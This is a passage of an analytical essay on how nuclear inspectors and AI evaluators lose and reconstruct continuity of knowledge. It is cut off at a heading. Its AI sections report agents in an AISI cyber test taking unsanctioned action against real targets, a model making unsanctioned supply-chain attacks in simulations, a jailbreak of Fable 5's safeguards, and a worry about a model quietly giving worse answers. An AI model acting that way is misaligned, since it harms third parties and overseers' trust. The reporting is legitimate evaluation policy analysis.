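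On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding information on the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Some inspections continued. By 27 February 2026 the IAEA had visited none of the damaged facilities but had visited every undamaged one at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material.

The agency relied on commercial satellite pictures of those sites. They showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, and regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency could not confirm the purpose of the traffic or the other activity. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60 percent material was intact. That may well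 be right, but they inferred it from indirect evidence and had not verified it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. This second interruption affected places that the first had not. In its February report, the agency could still confirm that, as of late December, nobody was reprocessing fuel (separating out the plutonium) at the Tehran research reactor or at a nearby isotope laboratory. By June, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it could no longer confirm this. It also reported that it could not verify Iran's uranium stockpile as a whole, whereas it had earlier listed the uranium "at the affected facilities".

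Since the war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. The reactor there runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so inspectors learn little from these visits about the material that worries the agency most.

In November 2026 the agency reported that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected Isfahan plant and called the lack of information about Iran's nuclear material "a matter of proliferation concern". It encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The bombed sites were still closed when the board met on 19 November. At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let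 inspections resume* (2026).

### Iran's reasons, and the replies

Iran has justified the interruptions on several grounds, which are stronger for some losses than for others. For 2021 and 2022 it argued that the extra monitoring consisted of "voluntary transparency measures" under a deal that the other side had already broken. The United States had left the deal in 2018. In October 2025 China, Iran and Russia argued in a joint letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated that Britain, France and Germany had also violated the deal, and so had no standing when they tried to use its "snapback" clause to restore earlier UN sanctions resolutions. The IAEA's board treats those resolutions as back in force since 28 September 2025.

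According to the IAEA, not everything Iran stopped in 2021 was voluntary. The agency regards modified Code 3.1 as a legal obligation that Iran cannot change on its own. The code requires Iran to supply design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, while the older rule lets a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. If Iran had been applying the modified code, inspectors might have examined the Isfahan plant before June 2025.

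Since then Iran has mainly cited security. Foreign forces bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards, and the agency's General Conference has passed resolutions that class such attacks as violations of international law. Grossi has repeatedly said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. In February 2026 Iran wrote that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it cited the American president's public threats against Iranian nuclear facilities and a US reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's programme.

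Confidentiality is part of the same concern, because a full report on the surviving uranium would give inspectors its location and could help an attacker if the report leaked. Iran also had a grievance about an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, after which inspectors took some pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency expressed regret, returned the pages, and maintained that nothing confidential had leaked. Iran barred the two inspectors involved.

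Grossi replies that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances or make cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. He has offered to adapt inspection procedures to Iran's security concerns within the terms of the agreement. Britain's ambassador, speaking for the sponsors of the November 2025 resolution, said it "requests no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

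The agency has the stronger legal case for the period since June 2025, because Iran's duty to account for enriched uranium never depended on the 2015 deal. Iran's fear of another attack was still reasonable, as the attack in February 2026 showed. That fear can justify special arrangements for visiting a bombed site more easily than it can justify 17 months without any report on the uranium.

### What a new baseline would take

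The agency has set out the steps for verifying the uranium. Iran would submit a special report on the nuclear material at each affected facility, along with updated design information describing what is left of the buildings. Inspectors would then have to reach the material, identify the containers, and weigh and sample their contents. They would also need to find the Isfahan plant and examine it for the first time.

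Inspectors could compare the result with the estimate for 13 June 2025. Suppose Iran presented 397 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The missing 44 kg would be about enough for one weapon by the agency's measure. It might be under rubble or have escaped from a burst cylinder, or someone might have taken it. Weighing the rest would not show which had happened. Inspectors would have to dig, take samples from the damaged halls and question the people who had moved the cylinders.

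If inspectors found all 440.9 kg, the agency could make a strong claim about the present state of that stock. It still could not rule out that Iran had enriched other uranium in the meantime, because since February 2021 it has not known how much ore concentrate Iran produced or how many centrifuges it built. A small hidden plant could in principle have run on undeclared concentrate while every declared cylinder stayed where it was. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activities until Iran applies the Additional Protocol again.

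The centrifuges would be harder to account for. In November 2022 the IAEA warned that a new baseline would take "considerable time to establish and would have a degree of uncertainty", and that this uncertainty would grow the longer the situation lasted. Iran would have to declare what it had made and what it still held. Inspectors would open the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022, check that they were complete and authentic, and compare them with Iran's records.

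Those recordings cover less than a quarter of the time since February 2021, and for much of the period they cover, Karaj is missing. They may also no longer exist. Inspectors left sealed data at the Tehran Research Centre and at the Isfahan workshops, and the strikes of June 2025 hit a building at the research centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. The agency has not been able to check whether the recordings survived.

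The bombing also complicates any count of centrifuges. More than 20,000 stood in the enrichment plants before the strikes, which badly damaged the underground halls at Natanz and probably those at Fordow. If inspectors cannot find a machine listed in Iran's records, it may be crushed in one of those halls, or Iran may have moved it. If Iran built centrifuges after February 2021 and never recorded them, a new inventory would not reveal that they were missing.

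## Reconstructing an unwatched past: North Korea, South Africa and Iraq

When inspections in Iran stopped in June 2025, the IAEA had a recent figure for the country's enriched uranium. It has never had a baseline for North Korea. By the time its inspectors arrived there in 1992, the country had been running a reactor for six years and had separated some plutonium. The inspectors first had to check the government's account of a period that no outsider had watched, and the agency has still not been able to complete that check.

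### The samples of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it sent the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. The most important facilities were at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of Pyongyang. A small reactor there, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, runs on natural uranium and uses graphite to slow neutrons. North Korea calls another plant at the site the Radiochemical Laboratory. It can dissolve used fuel and separate the plutonium. According to the initial report, the plant had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from the reactor.

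Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste that North Korea presented as the products of that single run. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and at what power, so the plutonium, the waste and the reactor's declared history should all fit together. There is also a way to date the separation. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. If t is the number of years since the separation, then approximately

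americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three about 16. Samples with clearly different ratios therefore come from different runs. According to published accounts of the agency's results, the runs took place in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, briefed the UN Security Council in April 1993. In remarks published by the IAEA (1993), he compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that there was also plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste inspectors had not seen. Inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

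North Korea blamed the agency's calculations. It also said, in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995), that its scientists had poured solution from an early experiment into the waste tank in 1975. This might account for the odd waste, but it would not explain why the plutonium itself did not fit the declared history of the fuel, another mismatch in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

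Finding the missing waste would have helped to settle the matter. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram produced about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. One was a building where agency officials had seen a single storey containing military equipment in September 1992. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. The other site was laid out like a waste store that inspectors knew from Iraq. In autumn 1992 someone had covered it with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees.

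In February 1993 the IAEA asked to take samples at both places under its power of "special inspection", which it had never before used at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

### The fuel rods of 1994

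Inspectors had another way to check the plutonium account, because most of the fuel was still in the reactor. North Korea said this was the first core, loaded before the reactor started up in 1986. If so, nearly all the plutonium the reactor had made was still inside it. American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea had replaced some of the fuel during a long shutdown in 1989, which would have allowed it to separate far more plutonium than it declared.

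An inspector can measure how much energy a fuel rod has produced, but must know where the rod sat in the reactor to estimate roughly how long it was there. Fuel burns faster near the centre of the core, where neutrons are most plentiful. If it burned twice as fast there as at the edge, a rod that spent four years at the centre would look much like one that spent eight years at the edge. The agency therefore wanted to select particular rods as they came out, keep them separate and secure them for measurement later. It told North Korea this in February 1993, more than a year before the unloading.

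The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes how the opportunity was lost. On 12 May 1994 North Korea said that it had already begun to unload the core. It received a team for talks at the end of the month but declined to pause, and the team concluded that at the current pace the chance to select the rods would be gone within days. The Security Council urged North Korea to proceed only in a way that preserved the possibility of measurement, and the agency offered three procedures that it thought posed no technical or safety problems. The agency rejected North Korea's own proposal because that method could not have shown whether this was the first core. By early June the rods were out, and the agency called the situation "irreversible".

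More than 8,000 fuel rods were in a cooling pond under IAEA cameras and seals, and inspectors could be reasonably confident that nobody had diverted any of them. The agency therefore had continuity of knowledge over the rods from then on, but it could no longer match each rod to its position in the core, so it had lost the best evidence of what had happened before 1994.

Inspectors had more success with a different gap at Yongbyon. Between February 1993 and March 1994, surveillance at the Radiochemical Laboratory failed for certain periods, and inspectors later found broken seals. They took samples and measured gamma radiation at selected points around the plant. Reprocessing recently used fuel leaves fresh radioactive contamination, and the results available by September 1994 showed no sign of it. Inspectors could partly replace the missing record because reprocessing would have left traces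 in a place they could still reach.

### A freeze without a duty to preserve

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993 but claimed a "unique" status. It would accept only inspections for the "continuity of safeguards", which it distinguished from carrying out the whole safeguards agreement. In a letter quoted in a United Nations (1994) document, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci wrote that such inspections were meant to ensure that nobody had diverted material "since the previous full inspection", which North Korea took as support for its position. The IAEA replied that cameras and seals were only part of a system that also needed regular visits, and that the agreement applied in full. Inspections that only established continuity since the last one would leave the years before 1992 unexamined.

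In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and three related facilities, and the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons plutonium. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before key nuclear components were delivered.

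This delayed the historical question for years, and evidence could disappear in the meantime. In September 1995 the IAEA gave North Korea a technical paper listing the information it needed to preserve. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), the agency warned in January 1996 that without early agreement it might lose any chance of verifying the initial declaration. In June North Korea replied that preservation should depend on progress with the Agreed Framework, and that existing monitoring already preserved a good deal. It also offered its own paper, which the agency welcomed as a step forward. But the paper didn't include a way to carry out the measures, and it left out important places, including the waste sites and a pilot plant that had made the reactor's first fuel. North Korea said it had already dismantled the pilot plant.

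North Korea also refused monitoring equipment for the tanks of liquid waste and would not let inspectors measure the plutonium in the spent fuel. From 1996 to 2000, an American and North Korean team packed the fuel rods into steel cans for storage. Inspectors had hoped to measure the plutonium during the transfer, but they could confirm only that the rods were used fuel. A later measurement would be less accurate and might require opening the cans, at considerable extra cost.

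The agency's member states and the United Nations General Assembly repeated the request to preserve information year after year. By 2001 inspectors had seen some technical records, but North Korea refused to let them seal the records, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People’s Republic* (2001). The agency estimated at the time that verifying the whole declaration would take three to four years with full cooperation.

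North Korea had a fair argument for postponing verification, since the Agreed Framework allowed it to, but a much weaker one for not preserving the evidence. Records sealed in a North Korean building would have disclosed nothing until both sides agreed to open them, and the operators could have kept working copies. Goldschmidt (2018), who ran the IAEA's safeguards department in the last years of the freeze, blames the framework's imprecise wording in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* for North Korea's refusal to allow sampling and measurements during that period. An agreement that delays inspection needs to separately require the preservation of the evidence the inspection will depend on, list the items, and allow inspectors to seal them. Otherwise the inspected party can let the evidence decay without breaking the agreement.

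### Out, in and out again

In October 2002 the United States said that a North Korean official had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the framework collapsed. On 12 December North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. It argued that the freeze was an arrangement with Washington, so ending it did not concern the agency. The IAEA answered that the safeguards agreement also required many of the same devices, and on 21 December it sent a list of the devices that had to stay.

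On 21 December 2002, North Korea broke most of the seals at the reactor and disabled cameras there. It did the same the next day at the pond holding the 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December it had moved on to the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) said that re-establishing "continuity of knowledge" would require new seals and cameras as well as fresh measurements of the nuclear material. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

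Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a six-country deal. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) shows that how much they could reconstruct of the previous four and a half years varied by building. One part of the fuel plant, already badly corroded in 2002, had deteriorated further and showed no sign of use, which is good evidence that nobody had run it. In another building, a line that converted uranium oxide was still operating, and inspectors could not estimate how much it had produced. The operator said that two full loads of fresh fuel had gone to the reactor. This agreed with the agency's estimate of the remaining fuel. The agency could make the comparison because inspectors had verified the stock in December 2002, just before they left.

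North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed a group of visitors what appeared to be an enrichment hall at Yongbyon, in a building of the fuel plant that inspectors had monitored. The hosts said the hall held about 2,000 centrifuges and that construction had started in April 2009, the month the inspectors left.

The 2009 figures have since been useful mainly for identifying what the agency does not know. The fuel rods that inspectors saw that year were too few for the three full loads the reactor needed for its operating cycles between 2013 and 2022. North Korea must have obtained more, and the agency could not determine the source.

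### Pictures from above

Since 2009 the IAEA has relied on satellite images and published material. Images show construction and some kinds of operation fairly well. In December 2023, for example, the agency saw melting ice and steam where a new reactor at Yongbyon discharged its cooling water, and concluded that the reactor had started up. But *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) says that without access the agency cannot confirm the operational status of any facility or the purpose of the work inside.

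38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) found from satellite pictures that the steam plant serving the Radiochemical Laboratory had run for several months in 2021, about as long as past reprocessing campaigns. But the steam could also have been used to process leftover uranium solution or treat old waste, and the pictures could not show which of the three had happened.

Outsiders also can't assume that old evidence stays where it was. In March 2023 the IAEA saw that someone had removed the soil and vegetation over a radioactive waste store north of the laboratory, exposing the tanks and compartments. Concrete pads appeared there later. If workers remove or mix such waste, inspectors may learn much less about the past from future samples.

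The agency's reports in 2026 described a growing programme. In August the agency identified a second enrichment facility at Yongbyon, a two-storey building with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that analysts matched state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the building under construction. The identification therefore depended partly on pictures that North Korea had chosen to publish. The agency also saw indications that a new annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, had started operating in January.

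On 18 November Grossi told the board that another extension, to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, had been "externally complete" since late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). He called the expansion "a cause for serious concern". In April, Euronews had quoted him as saying that he expected a significant rise in enrichment capacity, but that the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit. The outside of a building reveals little about how well the machines inside run or to what level they enrich.

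### Measuring old production in the reactor itself

If inspectors return, they will not have to rely entirely on what North Korea tells them. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter proposed methods for estimating past production from physical evidence left in nuclear facilities, and called this nuclear archaeology. The best-developed method uses a reactor's graphite, so it suits reactors like the one at Yongbyon.

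The neutrons that make plutonium in the fuel also pass through the graphite around it, where they change tiny impurities. Titanium-48, for instance, becomes titanium-49 when it captures a neutron. For a modest exposure, the fraction that changes is approximately

fraction converted = σ × Φ

Here σ is the isotope's cross-section, a measure of how readily it captures neutrons, and Φ is the number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre over the reactor's life. For titanium-48, σ is about 7.8 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. If Φ is 10²¹, about 0.8 percent of the titanium-48 has become titanium-49. This raises the ratio from its natural value of about 7.3 atoms of titanium-49 per 100 of titanium-48 to about 8.2, a change that a mass spectrometer can easily measure. Because the method compares two isotopes of one element, it doesn't require knowing how much titanium the graphite originally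 contained.

Inspectors would drill small samples from many positions in the core and work out the exposure at each. They would then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium the fuel at each position had produced, and add up the estimates to get the lifetime total. Different impurities suit different exposures. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons so readily that very little would survive an exposure of 10²¹, which makes it better for reactors that have run only briefly.

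American researchers tried the method in the 1990s on a British power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales, whose operating history was available for comparison. According to published assessments, the error is a few percent for a well-documented reactor. The larger the programme, the more plutonium that error represents. For a reactor that has made 4 tonnes of plutonium, a 3 percent error is 120 kg, 15 times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. For 60 kg, a 5 percent error is only 3 kg.

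The uncertainty for Yongbyon is much greater than even the larger of these percentages. *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure* collects estimates based on the reactor's observed operation, including 25 to 48 kg from the physicist Siegfried Hecker in 2021, and 31 to 35 kg up to 2016 from David Albright, who studies nuclear programmes. A model of the reactor core gives 46.7 to 76.6 kg up to the end of the reactor's 2019 campaign. Some of the disagreement comes from the different end dates, but the last range alone spans 30 kg, enough for nearly four bombs by the IAEA's measure.

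Operating records provide a separate estimate of plutonium production. In May 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages on the reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so one logged at 20 megawatts for 300 days should have made about 5.4 kg. Analysts can check the logged power against the recorded flow and temperature of the cooling gas, the number of days against old satellite images, and the plutonium in the spent fuel against the output of the reprocessing plant. They can then compare the total with the estimate from the graphite. A forger would have to keep the records consistent with all of this, including measurements made after the forgery.

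American newspapers reported in June 2008 that laboratories had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages of the records. The traces suggested that the records had been near an enrichment programme that North Korea still denied, but they could not show how large the programme was or where the particles came from.

The full comparison never took place. The United States said in October 2008 that North Korea had agreed to sampling. A month later North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, document checks and interviews with technicians, and talks on verification failed that December. Refusing samples is the simplest way to defeat nuclear archaeology. A host could also replace irradiated graphite with fresh blocks, or demolish the core. Poor design information makes the computer model less reliable, and an estimate for one reactor does not cover plutonium from another. Graphite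 samples show how much plutonium the fuel produced, but not whether anyone separated it or where it went. The method cannot measure enriched uranium production, now a large part of North Korea's programme.

The method has also become less useful over time. While the reactor was frozen from 1994 to 2002, graphite samples could have shown its total plutonium production up to the freeze, which was close to what the IAEA needed to check the 1992 declaration. North Korea restarted the reactor in 2003 and has run it for much of the time since, so a sample taken today would show total production since 1986. To recover the earlier figure, inspectors would have to subtract the later production, most of which took place while they were absent. If the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams, it would always have been far too small to detect this way.

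### South Africa opens its books

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and had begun a seventh. It dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that October. Inspectors could measure the highly enriched uranium that South Africa presented, but, as in North Korea, they also had to find out whether the country had made more.

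Most of it came from a pilot enrichment plant that had opened in the 1970s and closed in 1990. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a much larger quantity of leftovers, called tails, with less. The uranium-235 that went in has to equal the uranium-235 that came out:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails + losses

Small errors in the tails add up. In 100 tonnes of tails, an error of only 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content amounts to 10 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The first calculations for the South African plant showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors could pursue it because the daily operating records had survived, the tails were still in their containers and the people who had run the plant could explain what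 they had done.

South Africa did not cooperate fully at first. It declared the uranium in 1991 without saying that it had come from weapons, and President F.W. de Klerk announced the former weapons programme only in March 1993. The government had also destroyed many of the weapons documents, including designs. But it had kept records of the dismantling and of the enriched uranium's movements, and after the announcement it let inspectors, including weapons specialists, visit the former weapons sites and question the staff. Later in 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared quantity was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

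That was a judgement of consistency, subject to some measurement error, and did not prove that every gram was there. The agency has never been able to say nearly as much about North Korea, even though its plutonium programme in 1992 was smaller. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other governments to believe it, so its officials had a reason to help explain awkward results.

### Iraq and the assumptions of 2002

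After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and dismantled it over the next seven years. By 1998 the IAEA had a coherent account of the programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Apart from brief yearly checks of some declared uranium, they were away until November 2002.

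Intelligence agencies had little evidence from inside Iraq for judging what it had done in those four years. In October 2002 most American agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied heavily on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the Central Intelligence Agency thought were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets.

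Iraq's own conduct made the mistake easier. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons, with no inspectors present and few records. When it later admitted this, inspectors could not confirm how much it had destroyed and listed the rest as unaccounted for. Many officials then treated the unaccounted-for weapons as ones Iraq still had. Iraq could not prove otherwise, because it had destroyed the best evidence of its compliance along with the weapons.

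In March 2003, after about three months and 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

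A Senate committee criticised the intelligence agencies in 2004 for "layering", or building one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, all three have only a 51 percent chance of being true together. An analyst who treats each assumption as settled will still report the conclusion with confidence. The agencies also tended to attribute missing evidence to successful concealment, and on that reasoning a search that found nothing could not count in Iraq's favour.

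The opposite assumption would have been no safer as a general rule. Before 1991, many governments were reassured by clean inspections of Iraq's declared sites, and they were badly wrong. The Stimson Center points out that Syria's undeclared reactor also went undetected until it was destroyed in 2007. After a gap in access, an analyst can say what inspectors last verified, what outside evidence has appeared since and which explanations would fit it. The IAEA does roughly this for North Korea when it writes that a steam plant's operation is "consistent with" waste treatment or maintenance. Such wording frustrates governments that have to make a decision, but it keeps a guess from being treated as a fact.

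### What a reconstruction needs

Physical traces are the hardest evidence to fake, and they can survive for decades. But they rarely contain dates or names, and later activity can obscure them, as has happened to Yongbyon's graphite. Records made at the time, such as a reactor's shift logs or an AI developer's server logs, show the sequence of events, which physical traces do not. These records are easier to alter, so inspectors need to check them against physical traces or independent records.

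Both kinds of evidence are much less useful if inspectors cannot tell which item is which, and this information is unusually easy to lose. In 1994, North Korea made the history of its reactor core unrecoverable just by unloading the fuel rods without tracking their positions to the agency's standards.

The last condition is a custodian who is willing to help. South Africa's staff could explain a discrepancy that might otherwise have remained unresolved in the agency's accounts. Willingness can make up for some missing documents, but not all. Iraq's officials could not document the destruction of 1991 even when they were telling the truth about it. A custodian's attitude can also change. South Africa hid its programme for well over a decade before it opened the plant's records, and those records were useful in 1991 because someone had kept them while the government had no intention of showing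 them to anyone.

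## How evaluators lose access to frontier models

In Iran and North Korea, the government under inspection usually decided when inspectors had to leave. An AI evaluator can lose access because of the developer or the developer's government, or because the evaluator itself chooses to stop. It may also keep part of its access.

| Form | Who usually causes it | What stops | Effect on earlier knowledge |
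|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut-off | A government or the developer | All use of a model that evaluators already had | Breaks it, because follow-up and repeat tests stop |
| Exclusion from a new model | A government or the developer | Tests of that model never start | Leaves it intact, but it ages as newer models appear |
| Delay | A government or the developer | Tests start late, perhaps after release | The same as exclusion, until the delay ends |
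| Safeguards or rate limits | The developer | Certain questions, or tests that need many runs | Breaks it only if the limits are new |
| Retirement of an old model | The developer | Repeats of old tests, and new tests on the old model | Breaks it, perhaps for good |
| Loss of information channels | The developer, or staff who become cautious | Documents, explanations and informal warnings | Breaks it, sometimes without the evaluator noticing |
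| The evaluator's own pause | The evaluator | The tests it suspends | Breaks it for those tests only |

An evaluator that tests a model and then loses access to it has lost continuity of knowledge in the strict sense. An evaluator that never received the model has no baseline, and so no continuity to lose, like the IAEA at the new Isfahan enrichment plant. Never having had access can be just as dangerous, but the remedy is a first test rather than a repeat.

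### The "model access gap"

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, calls the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can use the "model access gap". It lists five mechanisms, starting with the one expected to do the most harm. A company may never release its best internal model, or may give it only to partners such as the military. It may release the model months after its own staff began using it. It may add safeguards that block requests its staff can make freely. Outsiders may face high prices or rate limits. Finally, staff can train the model on their own tasks, which outsiders often cannot do.

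The post is mainly about outsiders who want to use the best models to speed up their own research. One reply pointed out that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as the ability to train it further, look at its internals or write the opening of its answer. The mechanism the author ranked last is therefore more serious for an evaluator. The list also omits lost information channels and an evaluator's own pause, which hardly affect someone who just wants a capable assistant.

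The author argues that a fixed delay becomes more costly as progress accelerates. Suppose a model's "uplift" is the factor by which it speeds up software research. The disadvantage of being behind is then

uplift of the newest internal model ÷ uplift of the model outsiders have

Using figures from a published forecast, the post puts the newest model's uplift in June 2028 at 2.8, compared with about 2 for a model three months older, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio rises to about 9 in February 2029 (84 compared with 9) and about 20 in May 2029 (1,700 compared with 84). The author expects these numbers to overstate the problem, since most outsiders work on things that AI speeds up less than software. The forecast is also very uncertain. Still, an evaluator that receives a model three months late may be testing one that the company has already replaced with a much stronger model.

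The author did not expect safeguards to matter much and had seen no complaints from outside researchers, but several people complained in the replies. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for their group's AI control research. A METR researcher wrote that working permanently behind the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model at the time, would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure automated AI research. Another person stopped using Fable 5 for some work, partly because they worried that the model might quietly give worse answers instead of refusing. Others had no trouble. These are anecdotes, but the METR researcher's concern is sound, because a low score on AI research tasks may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

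The author also thought there was perhaps a 10 percent chance that this would be the last generation of models sold to the public. A commenter doubted that companies could keep growing without selling better models. So far the commenter has been right about Anthropic, which has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 publicly.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. Mythos 5, which had far fewer of these safeguards, went to trusted organisations.

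Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company then disabled them for all customers. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the company had no way to separate citizens from non-citizens.

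The government cited national security. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let users search for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The jailbreak could be narrow and still raise a security concern, since it could defeat a safeguard Anthropic relied on when it decided to release the model. But the order went well beyond the reported problem. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately supplied with fewer safeguards, and it treated users differently by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak works.

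On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. The model returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days, with a new system for detecting jailbreak attempts. Foreign testers got access to Mythos 5 at different times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running it by 28 July, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing it only in September, after months of talks.

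No user is known to have kept access during those 19 days. The Center for AI Safety's timeline lists no exemption for evaluators and no test that the order interrupted. A summary that METR (2026) published on release day is the clearest evidence of how far outside testing had got. METR had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgement would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

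When the order came, at least one evaluator had a preliminary result and good reason to continue. Whether METR planned further tests that month is not public. For anyone who had begun testing Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, the cut-off was a gap in the strict sense. It was short, and the same evaluators could use the model again in July. But the results of a test of Fable 5's defences from 10 June applied to safeguards that Anthropic had changed by the time the model came back.

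OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series had a milder version of the same problem. On 26 June the company offered the models to a small group of partners and postponed the wider release at the government's request. It said it did not want this to become the long-term default. METR had already tested the strongest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release. According to one of the forum replies, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual restrictions. Evaluators without such an arrangement had to wait for the public release, which delayed the start of their work but did not create a gap in their earlier knowledge.

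### The institute's own pause

AISI itself decided on the next interruption. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to tighten its controls on internet access, monitor tests in real time and reconsider their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

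In the meantime, the institute kept testing with safer methods. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute examined whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. It used a tool in which another language model simulates the computer network, so the agent's actions cannot affect a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5. Such a simulation shows what a model tries to do, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the attack would have succeeded against a real network.

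The pause left a gap of about two months in the suspended tests. This was the least harmful kind of gap, because the evaluator chose when it began and ended, knew which tests it was missing, and could run them later on any model it still had access to. An outside evaluator that pauses testing for safety reasons still has its access, and a developer should not treat the pause as a reason to withdraw it.

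### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

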